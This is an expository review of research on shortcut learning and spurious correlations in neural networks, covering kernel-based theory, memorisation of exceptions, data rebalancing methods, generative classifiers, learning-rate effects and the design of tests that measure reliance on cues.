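Cheng and Lippl put the weight on pairs at about 0.15 for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the most common nonlinear units. If the rest is divided equally between colour and shape, the formulas give 0.74 for zero shot and 0.57 for partial exposure. The first column, where the pair has a weight of 0.5, therefore exaggerates the problem for such a shallow network. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that as a ReLU network with random weights gets deeper, the weight on the full combination approaches 1. At that limit, the network works as a lookup table and cannot generalise to new combinations.

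### Why ρ cannot predict the answer

The formulas contain neither p0 nor p1 because each combination that occurs in training contributes one equation, and a second purple circle only repeats an equation. When a model fits noiseless data exactly, its answer depends on which combinations occur in training (the support of the data), not on how often each one occurs.

For example, suppose training contains no green circles (p1 = 0) and u = v = 0.25. As the share of feps that are circles, p0, rises from 0.01 to 0.99, the strength of the correlation, ρ, rises from 0.07 to 0.99, but the green circle's score stays at 0.14. The score changes only when p0 is exactly 0 or 1. At 0, there are no purple circles and the score is 0.33, as in zero shot. At 1, there are no purple diamonds and the score is 0, as in cue conflict.

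Training sets with the same ρ can also lead to different scores. The mixture with p0 = 0.825 and p1 = 0.25 has the same ρ as partial exposure but includes green circles, so an exact fit gives them a score of 1 instead of 0.14.

The argument holds only if the model fits the training data exactly and all examples of a combination are identical. In practice, photographs of the same combination differ, and training often stops before the fit is exact, so how often each combination appears also matters.

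### Larger tasks and deeper networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld studied the memorization leak in a task they call symbolic addition. Each input has two items with hidden values, for example from −4 to 4, and the target is the sum. The model trains on every pair in which at least one item has one of p chosen values. If the only chosen value is 0, it sees 0 with everything else but never sees 3 with 4. When the values average zero, the model's answer to a new pair is the correct sum multiplied by

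m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

S is the share of the representation that encodes each item on its own, like u and v in the example above. If pairs have no weight, S is 0.5 and m is 1. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, so the model answers about 4.7 for 3 + 4. With four chosen values, m rises to 0.89.

The factor depends on how many values the training pairs cover, but not on which ones. If the chosen values are −4 and 4, the test pairs lie between the training pairs. If they are −2 and 2, some test pairs lie beyond them. All the test pairs are held-out combinations in both cases, so only the range of values differs. When S is 0.4, the theory gives a slope of 0.8 for both, although people often assume that interpolation is easier than extrapolation.

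In the task for testing shortcut bias, the relevant feature depends on the context. Each input has a context and two features. Each feature has six possible values, three for each category. Feature 1 determines the category in one context, and feature 2 determines it in the other. The test inputs are those in which feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1.

The hardest version removes all nine such feature pairs from the training data. Of the 27 pairs that remain in each context, 18 belong to category 1 in the first context and 18 belong to category 2 in the second. Predicting from the context alone is therefore right for two thirds of the training data and wrong for every test input. With only four of the nine pairs removed, it is right for 18 out of 32 training pairs, or 56%. Removing pairs creates the spurious correlation without changing the labelling rule.

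Each kernel model got either all or none of the test inputs right. In the hardest version, a model succeeded only if its kernel gave pairs of components a high weight relative to single components, because the correct rule depends on combining a context with a feature. When fewer combinations were missing, a much wider range of kernels succeeded.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary image networks on both tasks. They built the inputs by combining handwritten digits from MNIST or small photographs from CIFAR-10, with each image category standing for a component. They used convolutional networks for the digit tasks. For the photograph tasks, they used ResNets as well as vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The training sets had between 20,000 and 40,000 examples.

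A sum of values for familiar components and combinations predicted the networks' answers to new combinations well, although the networks could have computed something quite different. In symbolic addition, their answers were compressed towards zero roughly as the theory predicts, but the ResNets and transformers followed the straight line less closely. Convolutional networks had slopes closer to 1 when they were trained on more of the chosen values. Placing the two digits further apart also raised the slope, because convolutional layers process small neighbourhoods and so tend to encode nearby digits as a pair and distant ones separately. Distance had a much weaker effect in the transformers.

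As predicted, the slope was mostly the same for interpolation and extrapolation. The exception was the comparison with four chosen values, where the slope was lower for extrapolation. In the context task, all three types of network did better than chance when few combinations were missing and worse than chance in the hardest version. Scores below chance are good evidence of a shortcut, because a network that had merely failed to learn the task would be right about half the time.

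Storing combinations can also help when a rule has exceptions. Cheng and Lippl trained kernel models on an ordering such as A > B > C > D > E > F > G, with the exception that E > C. A model with no weight on pairs learns a consistent ranking, so it can infer that B > F, but it cannot learn the exception. A model that uses only pairs memorises the exception and infers nothing. Models in between can do both, depending on the kernel and on how strongly training penalises large weights. When the researchers fine-tuned pretrained language models on similar orderings, the models generally followed the rule, and also made the kinds of systematic mistake that the theory predicts.

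### What makes a cue strong

In the worked example, u and v represent how much each feature counts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) investigates what gives a feature that influence, and distinguishes two properties, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data. In partial exposure, colour predicts the label correctly for 100% of the examples and shape for 75%. Availability is how easily the model can extract the feature from its input.

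The researchers varied the cue's availability and predictivity independently by generating each example from two hidden numbers, one for the defining feature and one for the cue. Each number tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The researchers multiplied each number by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and added the results. Multiplying the cue by a larger factor makes it more available but doesn't change its predictivity.

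When the features are correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier may use the cue to some extent, so Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network relied on the cue than that classifier did. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the cue was amplified enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive, for instance when it was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong.

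Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had little, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

The size of an object can have the same effect in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle was larger, the network relied more on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour was more predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object in front of them, which may help explain why networks so often rely on the background.

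They tested this on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or turning it grey all raised this accuracy. These changes left the background as predictive as before, so the improvement must have come from availability.

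They also used the NTK of a two-layer network to derive a rule for how the two properties trade off. In a linear network, amplification does not affect which feature the network is more sensitive to. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the amplification and μ is the distance of the class averages from zero before amplification. μ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and about 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. Taken at face value, the rule implies that the network becomes more sensitive to the less accurate feature once that feature's amplification is about 1.24 times the other's.

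The proof assumes that examples of the same class differ very little, and it uses a quadratic approximation of the kernel. The difference in sensitivity also appears only in a ninth-order derivative. The result is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Availability also affects how quickly a network learns a feature. With a fixed kernel and squared-error training, the error on the training data splits into patterns called eigenfunctions, and gradient descent reduces the error in each pattern independently. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ. After training for time t with learning rate η, a fraction e^(−ηλt) of the error in that pattern remains, so the error shrinks fastest in patterns with large eigenvalues.

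In the worked example, the colour pattern is positive for green and negative for purple, and the shape pattern is positive for diamonds and negative for circles. If all four combinations were equally common, the eigenvalues would be proportional to 1 + u − v for colour and 1 − u + v for shape. With u = 0.1 and v = 0.6, these values are 0.5 and 1.5, so the network would learn shape three times as fast as colour. Minimum-norm fitting also favours patterns with larger eigenvalues, because it penalises each pattern by its squared size divided by its eigenvalue.

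Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply this analysis to linear networks and clustered data in which the largest clusters consist of examples with the cue. They prove that, for clusters at similar distances from the origin, the directions of larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. The network therefore learns these directions sooner. They also have more influence on the finished classifier if the examples within each cluster vary. When the examples hardly varied, the boundary depended on the clusters' positions and not on how many examples they contained, which matches the exact fit in the worked example.

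Lim and colleagues find shortcuts in linear networks, which Hermann and colleagues found to be nearly unbiased. The two results concern different causes. Hermann and colleagues change how much a feature is amplified and assume little variation within classes. Lim and colleagues change the sizes of the clusters and show that these sizes matter because of variation within classes.

Earlier researchers attributed shortcuts to cross-entropy, a common training loss, because it keeps rewarding a network for moving examples further from the boundary after it has classified them correctly. Lim and colleagues show that with a strong penalty on large outputs, cross-entropy training produces the same boundary as squared-error training. That boundary still favours the larger clusters, so the reward for moving examples further away cannot be the only cause of shortcuts.

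For real photographs, Lim and colleagues define availability as the alignment between a labelling and the top eigenfunctions of the network's current NTK. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA and compared the true labels with "shortcut labels" built from the network's predictions on test data. The shortcut labels had higher availability, but the differences were small, about 0.02 on both datasets with cross-entropy. On Waterbirds, the spread between runs was larger than the difference. The shortcut labels also agreed with the true labels on about 99% of the training data, which leaves little room for their availability to differ.

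The result was clearer for pictures of dogs and cats in which the animal's colour was the cue. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights relied on colour, and the colour-based labels had higher availability early and late in training. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes dogs and cats, relied on the animals, and the true labels had higher availability throughout. The strength of a cue therefore depends on both the data and the network's starting point.

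The measure can also fail to identify a shortcut. When Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds and trained a network from scratch, its final predictions followed the background, even though the background had lower availability than the true labels. The network had begun by classifying every bird as a landbird, the more common class. The true labels were closer to this first shortcut than the background labels were, which raised the true labels' measured availability.

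### Where the kernel account fails

The kernel account treats similarity as fixed, but most networks change their representations as they learn. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that the NTK of their convolutional networks changed substantially during symbolic addition. Networks that started with a higher S still tended to have better slopes, but the values did not follow the formula. The theory predicted the direction of several effects in these networks but not their size.

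It also did poorly on representations that break its assumption about similarity. Across 1,800 models designed to encode the shape, size and position of simple objects separately, sums of values still described average behaviour fairly well. However, S did not predict the models' errors in symbolic addition, probably because the models encoded nearby positions as similar.

Some networks that learned their own features did not follow the theory. Fully connected ReLU networks did symbolic addition perfectly when the chosen values were −4 and 4. With −2 and 2, they were right on the test pairs that required interpolation but wrong on those that required extrapolation. The kernel formula gives the same slope for both training sets, so the range of the chosen values mattered for these networks but not for kernel models.

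Feature learning can also solve tasks that are impossible for the kernel models in the theorem, which use fixed kernels that treat all items as equally different. In one such task, a network learns that A and B are equivalent and that B and C are equivalent, and must infer that A and C are too. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained the same ReLU architecture with large and with tiny starting weights. The network with large starting weights stayed in the lazy regime and failed on new pairs, while the one with tiny starting weights succeeded. Its hidden units developed identical weights for equivalent items, so what it learned about one item carried over to its equivalents.

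*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between the lazy and rich regimes, and finds that intermediate settings sometimes generalise best. A network's place on the continuum depends on the size of its starting weights in different layers. Uselis and colleagues found that the available combinations can also change the representation. Their networks could tell features apart early on, but represented them as separate, additive parts only when training included more combinations. In the worked example, adding combinations to the training data would then change u and v as well as the equations.

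Feature learning can also make a shortcut worse. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network without assuming a fixed kernel. The true label depends on whether two yes-or-no inputs differ (the exclusive-or rule, XOR), and a third input is a cue that usually agrees with the label. The network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the examples where the cue matches the label by a wide margin, those examples barely change the weights further, and learning of the XOR rule remains suppressed.

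Here the cue hinders learning of the defining feature, whereas in a kernel model trained with squared error, learning one pattern does not slow down another. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones after the network has seen roughly as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the cue. The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When that share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the XOR rule but keeps the cue in a separate group of neurons.

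## How the number of counterexamples changes what is learned

When training includes all four combinations and every green circle looks the same, a kernel model that fits the data exactly will label green circles correctly, however few it has seen. Real photographs differ from one another, and a large network can fit each exception separately without learning the rule behind it. In that case, the number of conflicting examples matters, and so does how an experimenter changes it.

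### Learning the rule or memorising the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested whether larger models rely more on a cue. For CelebA, they trained ResNets of increasing width to recognise blond hair, with gender as the cue. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed, pretrained network, turned its output into between 1 and 10,000 random features, and trained a linear classifier on those features. For both, they reweighted the training loss so that each of the four groups counted equally.

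| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Networks that fit all training data | 0% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models that fit all training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, but without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

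The large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they had fitted every such example in training. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised these examples, using accidental details that do not help with new images. A large model can follow the cue and memorise the conflicting examples, or it can follow the defining feature and memorise the examples in which that feature is unclear. The researchers hypothesise that training favours whichever solution needs less memorisation.

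Two properties of the data determine which solution the model learns. The majority fraction sets the number of conflicting examples. The spurious-core information ratio is the variance of the noise in the defining feature divided by the variance of the noise in the cue, so a high ratio means the cue is clearer than the defining feature.

Suppose there are 1,000 pictures of daxes and feps with a majority fraction of 0.9, and poor lighting makes the colour misleading in 16% of them. A model that follows shape has to memorise 100 exceptions, while one that follows colour has to memorise 160, so following shape requires less memorisation. With a majority fraction of 0.8, shape would leave 200 exceptions and colour still 160, so following colour would require less.

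Simulations support this account. With 3,000 training examples, a majority fraction of 0.9 and an information ratio of 100, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at around 55%. Increasing model size no longer raised this error when the cue was replaced with pure noise. When all four groups were equally common, large models had a lower worst-group error than every small model.

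Sagawa and colleagues also prove a version of the argument for linear classifiers with extra noise inputs, which the classifier can use to memorise examples. The squared size of the weights it needs grows with the number of conflicting examples if it uses the cue, and with the total number of examples if it uses the defining feature. Minimum-norm fitting keeps the weights small, so it favours the cue when few examples conflict with it. A large enough classifier then misclassifies at least two thirds of its worst group, whereas one without noise inputs can keep that error below a quarter. But the proof assumes that at most about one example in 2,000 is conflicting, a far smaller share than in the simulations, so the simulations are better evidence about ordinary datasets.

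Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, later found more direct signs of memorisation. Applying a fixed perturbation to a fully trained network's training images changed its predictions far more often for conflicting examples than for aligned ones, as expected if the network had fitted the conflicting ones individually. This test finds conflicting examples without labels for the cue. Using them to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

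### Deleting, reweighting and adding examples

Suppose the 1,000 pictures consist of 450 purple circles, 450 green diamonds, 50 purple diamonds and 50 green circles. An experimenter can remove the correlation between colour and shape by deleting 400 examples from each of the two large groups, by giving each example in the two small groups nine times the weight, or by adding 400 new examples to each of the small groups. All three methods make the groups count equally, but they differ in how much a large model has to memorise.

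| Intervention | Distinct examples | Exceptions if the model follows shape | Exceptions if it follows colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 160 |
| Reweighting groups | 1,000 | 100 | 160 |
| Deleting aligned examples | 200 | 100 | 32 |
| Adding conflicting examples | 1,800 | 900 | 288 |

Deleting pictures makes it easier for the model to fit the data by following colour, and adding pictures makes it harder to fit the data by following shape. Reweighting does neither, because the model still has to fit the same 1,000 pictures.

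For linear classifiers, reweighting examples provably has no effect once the classifier can separate the training data. Without regularisation (a penalty on large model weights or a similar restraint), training with the usual logistic loss approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Reweighting an example doesn't change its position, so the boundary stays the same. Deleting the examples nearest the boundary can shift it.

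Sagawa and colleagues tested deletion by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. This left 3.4% of the CelebA training data (about 1,400 photographs per group) and 4.6% of Waterbirds. A large network trained on the reduced CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Average error was about the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With balanced groups, making the model larger lowered both errors.

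In simulations, Sagawa and colleagues replaced aligned examples with conflicting ones while keeping the total number fixed, which reduced the harm from using large models. They did not add conflicting examples to these datasets. Added examples have to be new, since copying old ones only reweights them. When few exist, researchers can generate more. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) proposes altering images until a classifier's prediction changes. If the alteration changed only a cue, the classifier relied on that cue, and adding the altered image to the training data weakens the cue's link to the label.

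### How balancing fared in later experiments

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments, using pretrained networks and 50 combinations of training settings per method. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cue is a negation such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The paper also tested group DRO, a training method that keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss.

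| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Deleting to equal groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Here reweighting did almost as well as deletion. Regularisation explains the apparent conflict with the earlier result. When Idrissi and colleagues looked only at models trained with little weight penalty and no early stopping, reweighting lost 12 percentage points on average and deletion only 1.5. Reweighting therefore works if training stops before the model memorises the exceptions.

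Early stopping also makes reweighting resemble deletion. Idrissi and colleagues reweighted by drawing examples at random, with the small groups drawn more often. After k draws from N majority examples, the model has on average seen

N(1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ)

different ones. Even after N draws, this is only about 63% of them. The paper estimates that the best reweighted model for CelebA, which it says stopped after three passes, had seen 44% of the majority examples. This is a rough figure, because the paper's own table of settings puts the best stopping point at about six passes.

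Only about 7% of MultiNLI's sentence pairs contain the cue, so a model must learn much more than the cue to do well. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest one leaves about 4% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing so much data cancels the benefit of removing a fairly mild correlation, whereas group DRO keeps all the data and can make a smaller correction.

All these scores also depend on cue labels in the validation data, which the researchers used to choose training settings and decide when to stop training. When they used average accuracy for these choices instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Researchers who balance the training data therefore still need to know what the cue is.

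Later theoretical papers reach different conclusions about reweighting. *Contextures* (2025) argues that reweighting, including versions such as group DRO whose weights change during training, cannot improve on standard training because it produces models that are too similar to those from standard training. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining only a network's last layer and finds that well-chosen example weights can give much lower error than deleting examples. Its example is a simulated problem with unequal classes rather than unequal groups. Both results can hold because a last layer has far fewer adjustable parameters than a whole network, so it may be unable to fit every training example. In that case, changing the example weights changes which errors the model makes.

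Newer work also supports using small, balanced datasets. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness, reports a 2024 finding that pretrained models became much more robust when fine-tuned on a small balanced dataset than on a large unbalanced one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) selects training examples without group labels by estimating separately how hard their cues and defining features are to learn. Standard training on the selected examples, as little as 10% of the original data, outperformed specialised methods for reducing reliance on cues.

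### Geometric and statistical skews

The memorisation argument assumes that the defining feature is sometimes unclear, but networks also use cues when that feature predicts the label perfectly. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2021) begins with a case where a max-margin classifier should not use the cue. If the four combinations of feature and cue are points at the corners of a rectangle, the max-margin boundary runs parallel to two of its sides and does not depend on the cue, however unequal the group sizes are. A correlation alone therefore does not explain why such a classifier would use the cue.

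Nagarajan and colleagues found one explanation in the geometry of real data. They fitted max-margin classifiers to random features of handwritten digits and found that more training examples required larger weights, perhaps because a bigger sample contains more unusual digits. A classifier can therefore fit the few conflicting examples with smaller weights than it would need for the whole dataset. It can keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the aligned examples and the defining feature only for the conflicting ones. The researchers call this difference in required weights a geometric skew.

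For linear classifiers, the weight on the cue provably approaches 1 as the conflicting examples become much easier to fit than the whole dataset, and approaches zero as the two become equally hard to fit. At a weight of 1, reversing a cue with values of −1 and 1 changes the score by 2, which is enough to turn a correct answer with a margin of 1 into an error. In the digit experiment, accuracy with the cue reversed fell progressively as the share of aligned training examples rose from 50% to 100%.

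The second explanation, a statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. At the start, all examples have about the same loss and pull equally on the weights. If p is the majority fraction and the cue takes the values −B and B, the first update pushes the weight on the cue in proportion to

pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B

The push is zero when p = 0.5 and 0.8B when p = 0.9. When the two aligned groups are equal in size and the two conflicting groups are too, 2p − 1 is the magnitude of ρ, so the strength of the correlation itself affects learning here.

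Further training eventually removes this early reliance, but very slowly. As the classifier improves, its losses shrink, so training corrects the weights less and less. The cue's influence relative to the defining feature falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving this relative influence requires doubling ln t, for example by training for a million steps instead of a thousand.

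To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of each image, one with an aligned cue and one with a conflicting cue. They then repeated the aligned copies until these outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Repeating an image does not change the geometry, so any added reliance on the cue had to come from the statistical skew. A fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 both became more vulnerable to changes in the cue.

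How often a combination occurs can therefore affect what a model learns even when the set of distinct images stays the same, as long as training stops before its theoretical limit. Reweighting can cancel the initial push towards the cue, but it doesn't change the images or their positions, so the geometric skew remains. Deleting images can reduce both the initial push and the skew.

### How few correlated examples are enough

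In the datasets above, most examples support the spurious correlation. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, instead studied what happens when very few examples contain the cue. They added a pattern, such as a small square or random noise, to between one and several thousand training images of a single class. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1.

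With the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered images were enough to produce a clear effect in all three datasets, each with at least 50,000 training images. If three images out of 60,000 contain the pattern and their class makes up a tenth of the data, the correlation coefficient is only about 0.02. But every training image with the pattern belongs to that class, so the training data contain no counterexamples. As in partial exposure, which combinations of pattern and class appear in training matters more here than the correlation coefficient.

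Natural cues can have the same effect. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as autumn or water. Yang and colleagues removed one context from the training data, then put back photographs of just one kind of object in that context. In five of nine trials, ten such photographs made a pretrained ResNet-50 significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that context for that kind of object. The weaker result suggests that artificial patterns, which look identical in every image, are easier to learn than real backgrounds.

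Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so a standard test would miss the problem. Yang and colleagues also analysed a linear model and found that its reliance on a clear cue jumps almost as soon as the cue appears in training, rather than rising gradually as the cue becomes more frequent. Penalising large weights and adding noise to the inputs reduced their networks' reliance on the patterns, but no method they tried removed it completely. Networks with more parameters did not always learn the patterns more easily, so Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger size is harmful does not extend to every kind of spurious correlation.

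### When the data contain enough information

More data can help if it shows that the cue is unreliable. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies training data from several sources, called environments. The defining feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, but the cue's relation to the label may vary. A separation parameter, γ, describes this variation and is zero if the cue's relation to the label is the same in every environment.

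In Zhou and colleagues' main linear model, a learner cannot identify the defining feature, even with unlimited data, if the cue has the same relation to the label in every environment. The dax and fep task is easier because colour predicts every label and a single green circle contradicts the shape rule. Zhou and colleagues assume that the label also contains noise, so the cue adds useful information, and a learner can tell that it is spurious only because its relation to the label varies between environments.

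If the environments differ in enough ways to expose every cue, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number of those dimensions that define the label, and E is the number of environments. Halving γ quadruples the data needed. A few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

Zhou and colleagues used ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label, to test the effect of sample size. They set γ to 0.4 and measured accuracy after the link changed. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a training method that favours features whose relation to the label is stable across environments.

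| Method | 500 training examples | 2,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Colour removed from the images | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Training that suppresses colour information | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Standard training | 69.0% | 90.0% |

With 500 examples, standard training was 13 points behind the model that never saw colour, but with 2,000 it was only 3 points behind, so the choice of method mattered much less. Part of the improvement came from learning the digits better, since accuracy also rose by 11 points when the images had no colour.

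On CelebA and Waterbirds, changing the training data improved worst-group accuracy more than changing the training method. Group DRO reached 85% and 79% when the training data had a strong shared correlation, while standard training reached 89% and 84% without that correlation. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the variety of environments, because the strength of the correlation also changed.

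Even when the data are sufficient to identify the defining feature, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which trying every possible answer finds the feature from a manageable number of examples, but no efficient algorithm can, assuming a related search problem is hard. This is a worst-case result for specially built problems. The paper also lists conditions that make the task easy, and suggests that the familiar benchmarks roughly meet one of them because their cues are simple and vary strongly.

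### Changing the learner and leaving the data alone

A standard classifier learns the probability of a label given an input, and can rely on whatever feature is easiest to use. A generative classifier learns how probable the input is for each label, then uses Bayes' rule to choose a label. It therefore has to model the whole input, including the defining feature.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, they added many samples of random noise to it and had the model predict each sample under every possible label. They then chose the label with the smallest average prediction error. For text, they used a language model that computes how probable the words are given each label. They trained all models from scratch and chose settings without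 using the cue.

| Worst-group accuracy | Standard classifier | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers also did better on two datasets with new hospitals or new satellite images. The gain on CelebA did not require a generative classifier, since a standard classifier trained with equal weight on blond and other hair reached 68.9%, almost the same score. On CivilComments, the generative classifier's ordinary accuracy was much lower than the standard classifier's, at 79.8% compared with 90.6%.

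Li and colleagues argue that the benefit arises because a generative classifier can keep learning from aligned examples after it has learned the cue, by improving its model of the rest of each input. A standard classifier that has learned the cue already gets those examples right, so they barely change its weights, much as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis. Consistent with this, the training signal from majority examples in CivilComments quickly vanished for the standard classifier but persisted for the generative one. Network size does not explain the difference, because the generative objective still had the advantage when both classifiers had the same architecture and number of parameters.

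Generative classifiers do not always do better than discriminative ones. In a simulation with a reliable defining feature, a simple linear generative classifier put almost no weight on the spurious cue after as few as 16 examples. But when the researchers made the defining feature much noisier, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and conflicting test data. Generative classification also took an impractical amount of computation, especially with diffusion models, which have to process each image many times for every label.

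In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to a network's weights. Raising it generally made networks rely less on the spurious cue, up to the point where training broke down. This held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a pretrained vision transformer.

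The proposed mechanism reweights the training examples automatically. Early in training, a network relies on the cue and gets the conflicting examples wrong. Large steps quickly increase the size of its outputs, which makes these errors more confident. Cross-entropy loss is large for confident errors and almost zero for confident correct answers.

For example, suppose 2.5% of the examples conflict with the cue, and the network scores the label the cue suggests one unit higher than the other label. The conflicting examples then contribute about 10% of the total loss. If all outputs become five times as large, they contribute about 95%, and most of the next update goes towards correcting them. In experiments with ResNet-18, final accuracy on data without the correlation was closely related to the highest share of the loss that conflicting examples reached during training.

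This is compatible with the proof that reweighting has no effect once a model can separate its training data, because that proof concerns linear classifiers trained to convergence. A deep network can fit the same data in many ways, and the updates during training affect which solution it reaches.

The learning rate also complicates the finding that larger models rely more on cues. On ColoredMNIST, the gap between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 points for a fully connected network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for ResNet-50. Comparing model sizes at a single learning rate can therefore be misleading. The mechanism still requires some counterexamples in the training data, because without them the network makes no confident errors for large steps to correct.

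## Keeping, removing, reversing or replacing the correlation in the test data

To measure how much a trained model relies on a cue, researchers change the link between cue and label in the test data.

Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs that each have a small coloured square at the edge. In training, 95% of the cats had a blue square and 95% of the dogs had a red one, and the rest had the other colour. An experimenter can build five kinds of test set from new photographs.

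| Test | Squares in the test photographs | Aligned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation | Blue on 95% of cats, red on 95% of dogs | 95% |
| Cue assigned at random | Blue or red, with equal chances | 50% |
| Correlation reversed | Red on 95% of cats, blue on 95% of dogs | 5% |
| Cue absent | No squares | none |
| Unseen cue values | Yellow or purple | none |

Some researchers reverse the correlation completely, which leaves no aligned examples. Assigning the cue at random also leaves few aligned examples when the cue has many values. For example, if ten classes each have their own colour, a random colour matches the class 10% of the time.

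If accuracy drops sharply between the first test and the third, the model relies on the squares. It may still have learned to recognise cats, but give the square more weight than the animal when the two conflict. The test without squares gives better evidence of what the model has learned about the animals. A high score there shows that it can classify the animals without the cue. A low score is harder to interpret, because every training photograph had a square and removing it may itself lower accuracy.

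Comparing the test without squares with the reversed one shows how much harm a misleading square does. If the model gets 85% of the photographs right without squares and 60% of the same photographs right after the reversal, the reversed squares have changed at least 25% of its answers from right to wrong. Testing with an unseen colour shows whether novelty also causes errors. Yellow squares carry no more information about the label than random blue and red ones, so a model that does much worse with yellow squares also has trouble with the unfamiliar colour.

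None of these tests detects reliance on a cue that the experimenter has left unchanged. If most of the dogs are also outdoors, all five scores can be high even though the model relies on the grass.

### How accuracy depends on the mixture

The first three tests differ only in their proportions of aligned and conflicting examples. If q is the share of aligned examples, then

accuracy(q) = q × aligned accuracy + (1 − q) × conflicting accuracy

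A model with an aligned accuracy of 98% and a conflicting accuracy of 60% scores 96.1% when q is 0.95, 79% when q is 0.5 and 61.9% when q is 0.05. These scores lie on a straight line. Its slope is the difference between the two accuracies, here 38 percentage points, and measures the model's reliance on the cue. The slope is zero for a model that ignores the squares and 100 points for one that uses only the squares. The scores at any two values of q determine the line, so testing at a third adds no information.

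This holds only if accuracy within each group stays fixed. That accuracy may change if the new photographs come from a different camera, or if the balance of cats and dogs within the aligned group changes and the model is less accurate on one animal than the other.

The slope can also be misleading when conflicting examples are harder for some other reason. In natural photographs, for example, a cow on a beach may also be further away or partly hidden. Researchers who add the coloured squares to photographs can rule this out by putting either colour on the same photograph.

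### Reversed colours and new colours

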